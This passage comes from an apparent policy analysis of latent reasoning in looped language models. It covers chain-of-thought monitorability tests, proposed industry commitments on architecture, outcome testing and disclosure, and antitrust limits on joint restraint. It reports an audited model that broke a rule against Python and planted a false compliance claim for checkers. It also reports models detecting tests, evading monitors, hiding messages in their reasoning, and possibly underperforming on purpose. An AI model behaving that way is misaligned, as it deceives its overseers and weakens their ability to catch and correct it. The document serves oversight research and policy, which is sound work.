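and a model with twice the layers could handle tasks about six times as long. The post warns that the experiments had several confounding factors, and loops probably add less than new layers do. Still, a doubling of depth may not be a small change in what a model can do out of sight. The post's own judgement is that twice GPT-4's depth is not enough for a model to plan a robust way around oversight, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

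### Why critics expect depth to grow

Many of Astra's critics worried more about its successors than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn that OpenAI had set a precedent that rivals would follow and extend. Amir Efrati, who wrote the original article, agreed that Astra's reasoning could still be monitored and said his story was about what would happen as such techniques spread.

Greenblatt explained that a true statement about depth might reassure people too much, because a looped model could have a "dial" for depth that its developer has set low for now. He wanted to know whether OpenAI could already get better performance by running Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without text was above the previous trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in the next training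 run.

Unlike the developer of an ordinary deep model, the developer of a looped one can do most of the training with few passes and raise the number later, as Huginn's developers did when they ran it for up to 64 passes. A company under commercial pressure could therefore deepen its looped model within weeks, and outsiders might not notice.

Each increase in depth could also look harmless. If each new model were twice as deep as the last, the fourth would be 16 times as deep as the starting point, though no step would have been more drastic than the one before. Some researchers therefore think the only safe rule is never to take the first step. Hashim reports that they regard any architectural change that might weaken monitoring as "crossing the Rubicon", however small its immediate effect. This rule is hard to apply because adding ordinary layers also adds hidden reasoning.

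The best reason to doubt that recurrent depth will keep rising is that long loops may not improve models enough to justify the extra compute. The forum post lists recent models in which the number of passes has fallen as size has grown: 32 for Huginn, four for Ouro, and two for Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters. Z.ai's much larger GLM-5.4 also runs its looped layers only twice. If two passes are the commercial optimum at every size, developers have no commercial reason to add more. But these models were trained with present methods, and better ways of stabilising long loops would weaken this evidence.

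Another incentive Kahn mentions is that latent reasoning is harder for a competitor to copy by training a smaller model on the original's output, as American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing. This incentive is probably weak for OpenAI, because it has concealed its models' raw chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki writes that it did so mainly to keep training pressure off the chains of thought, and that preventing copying was a secondary reason.

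### How far monitorability fell

OpenAI measured Astra with the test suite it introduced in December 2025. Astra carries out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

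Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths when the monitor could read only the chain of thought, and it also scored lower when the monitor could see everything. It scored higher when the monitor could see only actions and final answers. OpenAI thinks part of this gain is real, because in some tests Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Other parts came from quirks in the tests.

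Most of the drop occurs because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty, so the monitor has less to read. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. The drop is worst at medium reasoning effort, where Astra's text is much shorter than Sol's and its score was lower on almost every test. Making the model reason for longer would reverse some of the drop but would take more computation.

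In two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when the written reasoning was equally long. Something in the prompt had shifted its answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This is a failure of faithfulness that longer reasoning doesn't fix.

Better monitoring of actions can't fully make up for this. OpenAI expects that very destructive acts would usually be recognisable without the model's reasoning. But if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to escape detection, Astra sometimes succeeded on tasks that needed little written reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal its reasoning on tasks that needed a lot. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to simpler misbehaviour.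 That is somewhat optimistic, because a task can require a lot of written reasoning without requiring any that looks suspicious.

The sharpest change was in controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Each test pairs a standard exam question with a rule for the reasoning text, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. The rules are harder to follow in longer text, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. The figures below are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

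| Model | Chains that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of rule. In one example, OpenAI asked the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. Astra did so while solving a physics problem correctly. GPT-5.5 spent much of its text discussing whether to obey and then broke the rule. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented models' difficulty with such instructions as reassuring. Controllability measures an ability, not a tendency to deceive, but a monitor's report that a chain of thought looks clean is weaker evidence when the model could have made it look that way.

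The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra separately. Without any written reasoning, Astra had an estimated time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the level of difficulty, expressed as time, at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Greenblatt said Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning (quoted in TNW).

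This is a more than eightfold rise in one generation, but the institute warned that contamination may have inflated it. If the problems or their solutions were in Astra's training data, the model might have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Other researchers will find the estimate hard to check because OpenAI has no plans to offer the setting that turns off written reasoning.

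The institute had limited time and couldn't complete any tests in which Astra worked as an agent, so it made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall. It found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, though more compressed than Sol's and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. OpenAI normally gives outsiders summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and the institute found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Such gaps limit what an outside monitor can check, even when the reasoning itself is legible.

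### Whether capability gains explain the drop

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra being more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, who studies the problem there, wrote that the company believed the cause was a jump in intelligence, not a change of architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI is more guarded in the system card, where it is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure and "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability specifically. It was still investigating the causes when it released the model.

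That second statement concerns only controllability and leaves out the growth in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Recurrent depth should affect that growth most directly. OpenAI also reports that the two abilities rise together across models. If loops improved reasoning without text, and that improvement made the chain of thought easier to control, the architecture would have contributed to both.

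Pachocki's depth figure can't settle this. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings. If the relationship between layers and unwritten reasoning holds for Astra, each doubling takes 1.3 times the depth, so Astra would need to be about 2.3 times (1.3^3.1) as deep as Sol for depth to explain the whole rise. That is well within the fourfold difference that Pachocki's statement allows. Depth would explain less of the rise if loops add less than new layers, and none of it if the two models are equally deep. Contamination could also account for part of the apparent rise. The calculation is too rough to show that loops caused the decline, but it shows that a small-sounding change in depth could have been enough.

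There are also signs of a change in training, because OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models. Indirect pressure on the model's reasoning might explain this. A general growth in intelligence doesn't obviously explain why the same kind of training would start to have a new effect. As Pachocki explains in his essay, OpenAI's rule is to supervise what a model produces and leave its private reasoning alone. But modern agents constantly talk to people, use tools and exchange messages with other AIs, and developers have to supervise much of that, so the boundary between supervised and private text has blurred. This results from how OpenAI trains and uses its models, and the company could in principle change it.

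Pachocki's other two causes are closer to pure capability gains. Models are becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter without any written reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 research supports a mixed explanation, since OpenAI named training methods and some architectural changes as influences alongside better text prediction.

OpenAI could test the role of loops fairly directly by training two smaller models, one with loops and one without, and comparing them at the same level of general ability. If Astra's loop count is adjustable, OpenAI could also measure how much unwritten reasoning each extra pass adds. If loops caused much of the drop, a developer could avoid that part of it by forgoing them. If OpenAI is right that loops hardly mattered, Astra's architecture did less harm than critics feared, but the outlook for monitoring is worse,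 because every developer that makes its models more capable will face the same decline.

### OpenAI's restraint and its unstated limit

Limiting depth counts as restraint only if OpenAI gave something up. It may have. Korbak wrote that the day a frontier company trains a fully recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest of the current era, and such views inside a company can affect its choices. But if Astra would have gained little from more passes, OpenAI would have chosen the same limit for commercial reasons. Greenblatt's question about whether more depth would improve performance is therefore important, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the limit holds Astra back.

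OpenAI also promised in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It promised to share more about its approach in the coming months. This is more than most developers have said, and it has the merit of covering every cause of decline in monitoring, including those unrelated to loops.

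As a commitment, though, it has large gaps. OpenAI doesn't say what the limit is, which tests would show that a model had exceeded it, or who would decide. The word "further" makes Astra's already reduced monitorability the baseline. The exception for new evidence of alignment would let OpenAI exceed the limit. OpenAI adds that monitoring need not mean reading the chain of thought and could include reading a model's internal activity. That is reasonable if the substitute works, but it would also permit a much deeper model based on a method that few outsiders could evaluate.

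By 29 September OpenAI had updated the system card several times, but it listed no changes to the chapter on monitorability. It then reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Because OpenAI's limit has no figure attached, neither the company nor its critics can show whether this result breaks its promise.

The release of Astra also shows how a company can justify accepting weaker monitoring. OpenAI argued that deployment was justified because Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. A well-behaved model does need less monitoring, but developers use monitoring partly to find out whether a model is well behaved. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that at the highest reasoning effort the model mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of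 samples. Apollo could count these remarks only because Astra had written them down. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

To offset the decline, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. TNW puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%. For comparison, looping saved at most 18% of training computation in the matched runs of *SMELT*. If a looped model needs much heavier monitoring than an ordinary one, the extra computation could cancel a good part of what the developer gained from looping.

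Pachocki's essay goes further than the system card. He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader measures are required. He doesn't believe that any lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also gives the main counterargument, that the world may soon need much smarter models to defend itself against dangerous ones. The essay gives no rule for weighing this argument against the case for slowing down.

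### The fear of a race, and what rivals have disclosed

Pachocki's first concern was how competitors would react. This concern makes sense if developers are in the assurance game, where each keeps its models' reasoning legible only while it trusts the others to do the same. In that case, a false report that OpenAI had adopted neuralese could do as much damage as a true one. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for self-improving AI at OpenAI, said that a race started by that false belief would be "incredibly stupid".

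OpenAI had only limited means of preventing one. Rivals had to trust OpenAI's depth figure, even though OpenAI had the most to gain from their believing it. Publishing the full design would have been more convincing, but competitors would also have learned that looping works at frontier scale and how to do it. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who doubts that the chain of thought is worth defending as a principle, argued at the time that disclosing frontier methods speeds their spread and can be justified only by an extraordinary public benefit. Disclosing a bound on depth is a sensible compromise, because rivals learn roughly how much hidden reasoning a model can do without learning how to build it. The bound would reassure them more if an outside expert had checked it.

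Outsiders know much less about the architectures of OpenAI's closed-model competitors, though some have speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is looped. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* describes an attempt to build such a design, citing research in which a recurrent model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. That result makes the guess technically plausible, but the project isn't evidence of how Anthropic built Mythos, because outsiders can design a looped model whether or not Anthropic did.

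Anthropic and Google both helped found the Frontier Model Forum, but one can't infer what either company builds from the Forum's norm on architecture. Several safety researchers at Google DeepMind want to preserve readable reasoning, but their views aren't a promise by Google to avoid loops.

The evidence on Meta and xAI is weaker. Meta's Coconut was a small research experiment and reveals little about how the company designs its commercial models. xAI's only link to the 2025 joint paper was a safety adviser.

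By mid-October 2026 Davies and Bearman had found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed only part of what outsiders would need to know about access and architecture. A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint would therefore have had trouble finding out what that restraint was, and OpenAI would have had as much trouble checking whether the rival had matched it. The speculation that Anthropic's Mythos used loops could have set off the same kind of race as the story about Astra, because a developer that believed it would have had a reason to add loops of its own, whether or not Anthropic had ever used them.

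## Three designs for an agreement: limits on architecture, test results and disclosure

Developers can match one another's restraint only if they know what each has committed to. In 2026 researchers proposed three kinds of commitment. Under an outcome commitment, developers could use any design as long as a monitor could catch the model misbehaving. An architecture commitment would rule out certain designs before anyone trained them. A disclosure commitment would let each developer choose its own design and standard of monitoring, but require it to tell outsiders what it had built and how well monitoring worked.

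### Hubinger's outcome commitment

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed an outcome commitment in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. He wrote that developers' reports on the risks from their own models rely most on the argument that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching them. The argument holds because such sabotage is too hard for a model to plan without writing, and because models are poor at controlling what they write. GPT-6 Astra's success at following rules about its own reasoning text weakens the second reason.

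Hubinger thinks latent reasoning is bad to the extent that it helps a model hide sabotage. Supporters of latent reasoning may reply that it won't, because researchers will be able to read the hidden reasoning with interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. Hubinger would have them demonstrate this through an agreement that developers would use a model internally only if it could not complete serious sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing. The monitor could use any interpretability method that the developer uses in practice.

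In the tests Hubinger has in mind, a model gets an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, and a monitor of about the same capability watches it work. The testers want to know whether the model could fool the monitor, even if it wouldn't do so by default, so they have to draw out its best attempt. Hubinger considers this step, called elicitation, the trickiest part. For now, he thinks, testers could train a model directly to evade the monitor and it would still fail. He expects that standard to be too strict in the long run. He would then match the pressure in the test to that in ordinary training, so a developer that rewards or penalises the chain of thought would have to test its model under similar conditions.

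A developer whose model fails can build a better monitor, improve its interpretability methods, or reverse the change that made the reasoning harder to follow. The rule would also apply to a model without loops whose chain of thought had stopped being informative. Hubinger suggests starting with less than a full ban, perhaps a joint statement or a call for legislation.

An agreement based on this sketch would need numbers, starting with the evasion rate that counts as a failure. If a model escapes the monitor in none of n independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about

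3 / n

so 300 clean attempts rule out rates above 1%, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts. The agreement would also need a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything never misses. And the parties would have to define "sophisticated". Astra might fail on tasks that need little written reasoning and pass on those that need a lot, so its result would depend on which tasks the agreement listed.

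Another participant asked how the argument in the risk reports could still be valid when both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently failed to monitor their systems adequately. This is partly because a test shows what a monitor can catch when it is running, and OpenAI's was not running on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman note that red-team exercises have found weaknesses in monitors' coverage, and they want developers to state any important difference between the monitor they tested and the one they use. An outcome commitment would need a similar clause, because otherwise a developer could test one monitor and use a weaker one without saying so.

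### The case for limiting architecture

A respondent in the same discussion tentatively preferred Hubinger's proposal to no commitment, but wanted developers to promise not to train neuralese models at all, mainly because of the pressure to ship a model once staff have built it. The respondent expected each new model to bring another argument over whether the testers had pushed hard enough and whether the test resembled real use, and expected these arguments always to be biased towards deployment.

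Hubinger's remedies look less practical because a developer would probably try extra training to restore the model's monitorability, then argue that this was enough, rather than pay to undo an architecture. Such training can work when a model still reasons in text. Bakker and Anwar improved three models that had become harder to monitor through compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on artificial documents. Their result gives little reason to expect that extra training could repair a model that no longer reasons in text at all.

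Turning back would also be easier for a developer that added the loops to a finished model, as Z.ai did, than for one that built them in from the start, because the first developer would still have the earlier version.

The respondent also objected that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone has thought to test for. An investigator reading a chain of thought can find something nobody was looking for, and a model could pass every sabotage test after its developer had lost that source of information. Some people also think neuralese makes scheming itself more likely, which a test of monitoring wouldn't address, though the respondent gave no evidence for this.

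Hubinger answered that evidence of harm makes a design easier to stop, but the respondent doubted that the evidence would arrive in time. A new architecture might leave the first model that uses it about as easy to monitor as its predecessor, and change only how fast hidden ability grows from then on.

Suppose that the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning doubles with each generation of an ordinary design and triples with each generation of a looped one. If both start at 10 minutes, they reach 20 and 30 minutes after one generation, and 80 and 270 after three. The 1.5-fold gap after one generation is easy to blame on noise. That is much harder to do once the gap is 3.4-fold, but by then the developer may depend on the looped design. The respondent concluded that the best time to have the fight was before companies had invested heavily, and while political interest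 was high.

This is a stronger argument against waiting for evidence than against the outcome commitment itself. The sabotage tests measure how much a model can hide, whatever the cause, so they could stop the 270-minute model even if nobody had traced the problem to its loops. But they would stop it late, when turning back would be hardest.

Others disagreed about whether anyone could write an architecture rule at all. One participant thought terms such as "neuralese" were too vague for consistent enforcement. Another thought a rule could ban designs with unbounded depth, because unbounded depth has a precise mathematical definition. This participant was certain that developers would have to deal with written reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language. They gave unbounded depth only about a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but thought it could quickly become a much more dangerous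 one.

Redwood Research's version of opaque serial depth supports that view, and it is available before training begins, when the respondent wants developers to decide. The respondent suggested combining the two promises, because a limit on architecture would make the agreement somewhat less dependent on the tests and give interpretability researchers more time.

### Publishing the evidence

The respondent was also interested in a promise by developers to report how monitorable their internal models were, without having to reach a given score. Perhaps an outside body would approve the methods and the unredacted results. Developers would have less reason to game a test they didn't have to pass. Researchers could also include tests that are too new or unreliable to decide whether a model may be used, such as checking whether auditors notice a fault that another team has planted in it.

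Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) sets out a detailed disclosure scheme. Companies would publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a bad design more easily early in research. To protect their designs, companies could state depth as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model. Outside evaluators might be able to check the claims without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving staff a way to report false claims.

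Depth alone doesn't capture all hidden communication, so companies would also disclose whether their AI agents exchange internal vectors or share memories that people can't read. They could report how much a design improves a model's ability without a chain of thought, compared with its overall ability.

About every six months, companies would also share their evidence on monitorability. Outside experts would check it against the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Redwood wants testers to use several levels of elicitation, from a simple instruction to fine-tuning, partly because a model might otherwise underperform on purpose. Models often detect that they are being tested. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5%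 of the real sessions OpenAI examined from Codex, its coding agent.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show they are acceptable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Such a policy would do more than reporting alone, because outsiders could point out when a company broke it. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to these architectures.

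The paper that Davies and Bearman revised in November 2026 began in July as an ICML workshop paper by Davies and Oliver Guest. It asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and to report four indicators.

| Indicator | What a developer would publish | Practice by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily people can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Google DeepMind reports this kind of score; Anthropic and OpenAI use other measures |
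| Faithfulness | Several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual computation | No developer reports a full set; Google DeepMind covers the subject in separate research |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | All three report figures, from different tests and set-ups |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | All three report it, but their figures are hard to compare |

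Testers need several tests of faithfulness because a model's written reasoning can mislead in different ways. The model may invent reasons for an answer it has already reached, write the text only to gain extra computation that the text doesn't describe, or hide a message in its choice of words. To look for hidden messages, testers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model's performance drops.

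The November revision combines outside access with details of the model's architecture into a fifth indicator. The architecture details are needed because a looped model still writes a chain of thought, and outsiders could read all of it without learning that the model now depended on it less. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures out of 25. Access to raw reasoning scored 22 and architecture details 17, and the gap was widest on how easily outsiders could verify the information and how willing companies would be to share it. They still included architecture, but left out training pressure on the chain of thought, which scored 12. They consider this pressure the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning, but outsiders can't verify it. Their indicators could therefore show that monitoring had become less reliable without showing why.

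The published results do show how each company's own models are changing. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, but has no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro when their chains of thought are equally long. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more of this control than Mythos Preview.

A common test would help outsiders compare companies. OpenAI made one easier to set up in April 2026 by releasing most of its monitorability datasets and the scoring code, as *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. But published test questions can end up in training data. Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but let them choose the test, partly to make gaming harder. The results are harder to compare when developers use different tests.

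Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the discussion about verifying commitments puts "the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to relying on an outcome commitment now, but a weaker one to a limit on depth, which an evaluator can calculate without settling those questions.

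### How the designs compare

| | Outcome commitment | Architecture commitment | Disclosure commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | Using a model that can evade the monitor; open to dispute because the result depends on elicitation | Training a design beyond the agreed limit; clear once the parties agree how to count | Leaving out or falsifying a report; clear, but a bad result is allowed |
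| Who can check | Evaluators with access to the model, its raw reasoning and the monitor | Evaluators who inspect the design or interview staff | Anyone can see whether a report appeared; evaluators must check its contents |
| How a developer could game it | Test too gently, or train on similar tests | Move hidden reasoning to a place the limit doesn't cover | Choose flattering tests, or report late |
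| Secrets at risk | Monitoring methods and model weaknesses | The design, or only its depth if evaluators keep the rest confidential | Depth, weaknesses and research priorities |
| Whether it allows safe latent reasoning | Yes, if the monitor still works | No, unless the agreement makes an exception | Yes |

An architecture limit is the clearest of the three but has several loopholes. Some looped models can run at different depths, so a developer could test one at a shallow setting and use it at a deeper one. Redwood Research therefore considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure. A developer could also use a very deep model to produce training material for a shallow one. The shallow model might inherit some of the deep model's dangers, so Redwood suggests that companies report this practice too. A group of deeply recurrent models can switch from exchanging text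 to exchanging vectors without a matching rise in measured depth.

Checking an outcome commitment requires the most access. Developers have already given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and raw chains of thought during a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw reasoning when an evaluation justifies it. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of accidental leaks. Access can still come with limits. According to Exame, the UK AI Security Institute said that OpenAI's temporary rule about which models could process Astra's full reasoning made the institute's evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

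### When a developer doubles its looping

Suppose a model has 60 layers, of which 20 run once and 40 run twice, so its effective depth is 20 + 40 × 2 = 100. The developer then runs those 40 layers four times instead of two. This raises the depth to 20 + 40 × 4 = 180, and the model still passes all the current sabotage tests. Conventional scaling would take about three years to add that much depth, at the 22% a year estimated from open models. Based on the rough relationship between layers and unwritten reasoning, the model could do tasks nearly five times as long without writing anything out, though repeated layers probably add less than new ones.

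Hubinger's outcome commitment would let the developer use the model, which is the right result if the tests are good. But if the developer reports only that the model passed, others can't tell how much of the safety margin is gone. If the model's evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 0.9% and the limit was 1%, the developer would keep its promise with almost no margin left. Publishing the rate would warn everyone that a further increase might put it over the limit.

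Under an architecture commitment, whether the change is allowed depends on the wording. A ban on full recurrence allows it, because the model still has to write out long reasoning. A depth limit of 150 forbids it, and the developer knows this before it spends anything on training. If the deeper model would have been safe, the limit blocks a useful improvement for no benefit. A limit on the number of loops would make less sense than one on depth, because the same number of loops can add very different amounts of depth. If only four of the 60 layers were in the loop, going from two passes to four would raise the depth from 64 to just 72, but a loop limit would treat this the same as the much larger increase considered here.

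Under a disclosure commitment, the developer may use the model but has to report the 80% increase. Under Redwood's proposal, an increase of that size might also trigger a new outside review. The four indicators from the July ICML paper might have changed little, since the model still writes readable text and the monitor still catches its misbehaviour.

Disclosure also has to keep pace with releases. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and the one for Astra on 3 September, eight weeks later. If developers reported only every six months, rivals could learn about a deeper model after its successor had come out. Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each release. In this case, only reporting with each release would have been fast enough.

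Combining these promises would handle the case better than any one of them alone. Developers could ban full recurrence, because the line is fairly clear and they give up almost nothing by respecting it today. For limited looping, they could agree on a depth below which they only have to report, and require any developer that exceeds it to show that monitoring still works. "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that the DeepMind Institute published in September 2026, takes a similar approach. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, and would make developers show that any move away from the chain of thought doesn't reduce monitorability. The developer would then have to produce the evidence that Hubinger wants, but before it came to depend on the new design.

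### Natural Language Autoencoders as a substitute for readable text

How useful such an exception would be depends on whether researchers can read a model's internal numbers well enough to do without its written reasoning. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders are an attempt to read these numbers. One part turns a vector of them into a plain English description, and the other is meant to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

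The method has found things that were missing from models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an audit of Claude Mythos Preview in which the instructions prohibited macros and Python scripts. The model used Python anyway and added a line to its code claiming it had used no macro. Its written reasoning did not mention anyone checking the work, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". In ten of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, though in most of the evaluations it almost never wrote this down.

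Researchers also learned things they had not set out to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had guessed the user was a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data. Reading internal activity might therefore preserve some of the open-ended information that the respondent feared losing.

The descriptions are still unreliable. They get the general topic right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time, and they regularly include invented details. In one benchmark, auditing agents that used the method identified the cause of a deliberately planted fault in 12% of runs. This was progress, because other tools for reading internal activity, and conversation with the model, almost never identified it. But a monitor with that success rate would miss most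 of the problems it was meant to detect.

A monitor might do better by combining many descriptions. If evidence of sabotage appeared in ten places, and each description had an independent 24% chance of getting the crucial detail right, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 94%

But the errors are probably not independent, because the same autoencoder produces all the descriptions. About seven or eight of the ten would also get the detail wrong, and the monitor would have to distinguish the correct descriptions from the rest without constantly raising false alarms.

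Another obstacle is that the method takes a lot of computation and reads one layer at a time. To read every layer pass in the 180-deep model while it produced 1,000 tokens, a monitor would need 180,000 descriptions. It could sample a small fraction of the passes, but a model with latent reasoning might then do its planning in the ones the monitor skipped.

The two main kinds of commitment would also treat the method differently. Under Hubinger's proposal, the method counts to the extent that it helps a monitor catch sabotage. Redwood Research's depth measure excludes text that training has strongly optimised to encode a model's vectors, so a developer couldn't use an autoencoder to lower the measured depth.

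Natural Language Autoencoders could help a model pass an outcome test if it still writes out its reasoning, but they can't yet justify replacing the written reasoning. Davies and Bearman likewise state that no validated translator for neuralese exists. A convincing experiment would give one monitor the chain of thought and another only the autoencoder's descriptions, then compare how much sabotage each caught at the same false-alarm rate. Researchers would need to use a model that does long reasoning in vectors and check whether training had taught it to hide information from the autoencoder, as training can teach a model to disguise its written reasoning.

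### No known joint commitment by December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, developers had announced no joint commitment on latent reasoning by early December 2026. Companies may have private understandings, but these would do little to reassure rivals that weren't part of them. The closest thing to a shared position was the preference for written reasoning in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which is not binding. OpenAI promised on its own to limit further losses of monitoring, but published no figure.

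The companies were working together on other safety measures. On 3 December, Trump administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out a voluntary White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones concerns architecture or latent reasoning. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could negotiate a limit at those meetings. The new auditors could also check depth figures if the companies agreed.

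## Antitrust law, the White House accord and public regulation

The six companies that signed the White House accord might break US antitrust law if they used one of their meetings to agree not to build a fully recurrent model. Even if the agreement was legal, nothing in the accord would stop a company from abandoning it. Joint restraint on latent reasoning therefore needs to be permitted under antitrust law and enforced under some other law.

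### How antitrust law treats a pact to forgo a technique

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could condemn a joint pause in AI development per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

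A pact to forgo latent reasoning would restrict much less than a pause. Each company could still train as many models as it liked, release them when it liked and set its own prices. But a plaintiff could argue that the companies had agreed not to compete on a technique that might make models cheaper or more capable. Lawyers at the US firm Holland & Knight describe an output restriction as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production, and a ban on latent reasoning could limit quality. The pact's narrowness is a good argument for applying the rule of reason, but a court might not apply it.

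Under the rule of reason, the pact would be easier to defend if customers lost little by it. Developers currently give up almost no capability by forgoing full recurrence, so plaintiffs would have trouble showing harm. The researchers whom Delaney and colleagues questioned guessed that full recurrence would eventually become ten times as efficient as written reasoning. If it did, customers would lose a great deal under the same pact. The pact would then be harder to defend in court, and the companies would be more tempted to break it.

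Courts may also refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers would be making a similar argument if they said that competition was pushing them towards unmonitorable models. Felstead accepts that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the companies' customers.

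A more promising defence is to make the restriction part of a joint project. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to ancillary restraints, which are restrictions reasonably necessary for a legitimate collaboration. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes this doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risks (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). For example, several developers might run a shared service that checks their agents' chains of thought for signs of an attack. The service couldn't read a fully recurrent model's reasoning, so the developers would have a practical reason to agree not to connect such models to it. They would find it much harder to justify banning experiments with recurrence in their own laboratories.

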